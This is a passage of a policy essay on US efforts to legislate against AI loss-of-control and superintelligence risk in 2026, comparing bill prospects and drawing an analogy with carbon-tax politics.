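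"We will only encourage superintelligence," Trump told the United Nations on 22 September, in a speech quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also announced that the government would replace "artificial" with "super" in "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams inferred that he did not know the technical meaning of "superintelligence". If so, his remark is poor evidence that he wants machines beyond human control, but it will still be awkward for Republicans to seek a ban on something the president has promised to encourage.

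The table sets out the American measures in order of how far they had got by December 2026.

| Measure | When it began or became law | Legal force by December 2026 | How it addresses extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | In force | Disclosure and incident reports, including for models that evade control |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | From January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 |
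| California's SB 1047 | Passed and vetoed in 2024 | None | Testing, liability and a way to shut models down |
| Utah's HB 286 | Died early in 2026 | None | Indirectly, through safety plans and incident reports |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced September 2025 | None; in committee at last report | Names loss of control and superintelligence; requires federal testing |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | None; under revision | Audits and incident reports |
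| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced 3 September 2026 | None; in committee | Main purpose |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | None; voluntary | Indirectly, through safety audits |

The accord is the only measure in the table that began after Coxon's resignation, and it binds nobody.

### What the next Congress could pass

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even with every Democrat in favor, a bill would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and, if every House member voted, up to 31 Republican representatives. A modest bill could plausibly win four Republican senators. A ban on superintelligence that Trump opposed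 would probably need every Democrat and enough Republicans in both chambers to override his veto.

Democrats also disagree about who should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House committee on it, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their committees' jurisdiction. A special committee could keep the House's attention on AI after news coverage fades, but the existing committees write most laws and may not cooperate with a rival.

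The loudest warning about AI has little effect on what Congress does, judging by the bills that had moved furthest by December. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the bill would change how the federal government issues construction permits and direct regulators to protect customers from the energy costs of data centres. The bill addresses a complaint that many voters raise with canvassers, but not the fear of losing control of AI. It might even help companies build faster if it made permits easier to get.

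Restrictions on chip exports also had good prospects, and they fit Kingdon's account closely. The policy already existed, and so did a group of legislators in both parties who wanted it to be stricter. The problem emerged in late October, with reports that a foreign intelligence agency might have targeted the head of Nvidia. Members of Congress then pushed to add tighter controls to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. If they succeed, the first binding federal restriction on AI after the September surge may result more from a spying scandal than from warnings about extinction. The restriction would lower extinction risk only if American companies used their longer lead to slow down.

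Advocates could prepare for something similar. Common Dreams reports that in his December speech Sanders described recent disruptions in air travel, banking and email, along with attacks by "rogue" AI agents, as a possible beginning of worse breakdowns. If a much more serious incident occurs in 2027, legislators will look for a bill already written. They will probably choose one that fits the incident, so a large cyberattack by AI agents might lead to rules about testing and containment sooner than to a ban on systems that do not yet exist.

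### Alarm without a carbon tax

Climate change offers a longer test of whether concern turns into law. Roughly two thirds of Americans tell pollsters they are worried about global warming, and economists have long recommended a carbon tax as a cheap way to reduce emissions. Although both the problem and this policy have been known for decades, the United States has no national carbon tax.

Voters in Washington State, who are more liberal than the national average, rejected a carbon tax in 2016 by 59 to 41 per cent and a carbon fee in 2018 by about 57 to 43. The French government abandoned a planned rise in fuel taxes after it set off the *gilets jaunes* ("yellow vests") protests of 2018. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it two years later. Canada returned most of the money from its consumer carbon charge to households, but the charge became so unpopular that the party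 that had created it ended it in 2025. People in these places objected to a cost they could see at the petrol pump or on a bill, and most people in each place did not think climate change was a hoax.

Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991, and carbon taxes or trading schemes now cover about a quarter of the world's emissions. Washington State's voters had twice rejected a carbon charge, but in 2021 its legislature set a limit on emissions and made large polluters buy permits, which also raises prices, though less visibly than a tax. Opponents put the law's repeal on the ballot in 2024, when it was already funding buses and other public projects, and 62 per cent of voters chose to keep it.

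The immediate losses from a ban on superintelligence would fall on a few companies and their investors. Most voters would give up only benefits they have never had, so they should accept a ban more easily than a carbon tax. Resistance should come mainly from industry, as it did over SB 1047. The temporary pause is more like a carbon tax, because it would stop improvements to products people use every day and could reduce the value of retirement savings if investors had counted on rapid progress.

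Most polls that show support for a pause have not mentioned such drawbacks. The Quinnipiac question about safety standards did mention slower development, but that is an abstract loss to someone who does not work in AI. Pollsters learned how much support for climate policy depended on price by asking people what they would pay each month. They could similarly ask whether voters would still want a pause if their retirement savings fell by a tenth, or if China continued developing AI.
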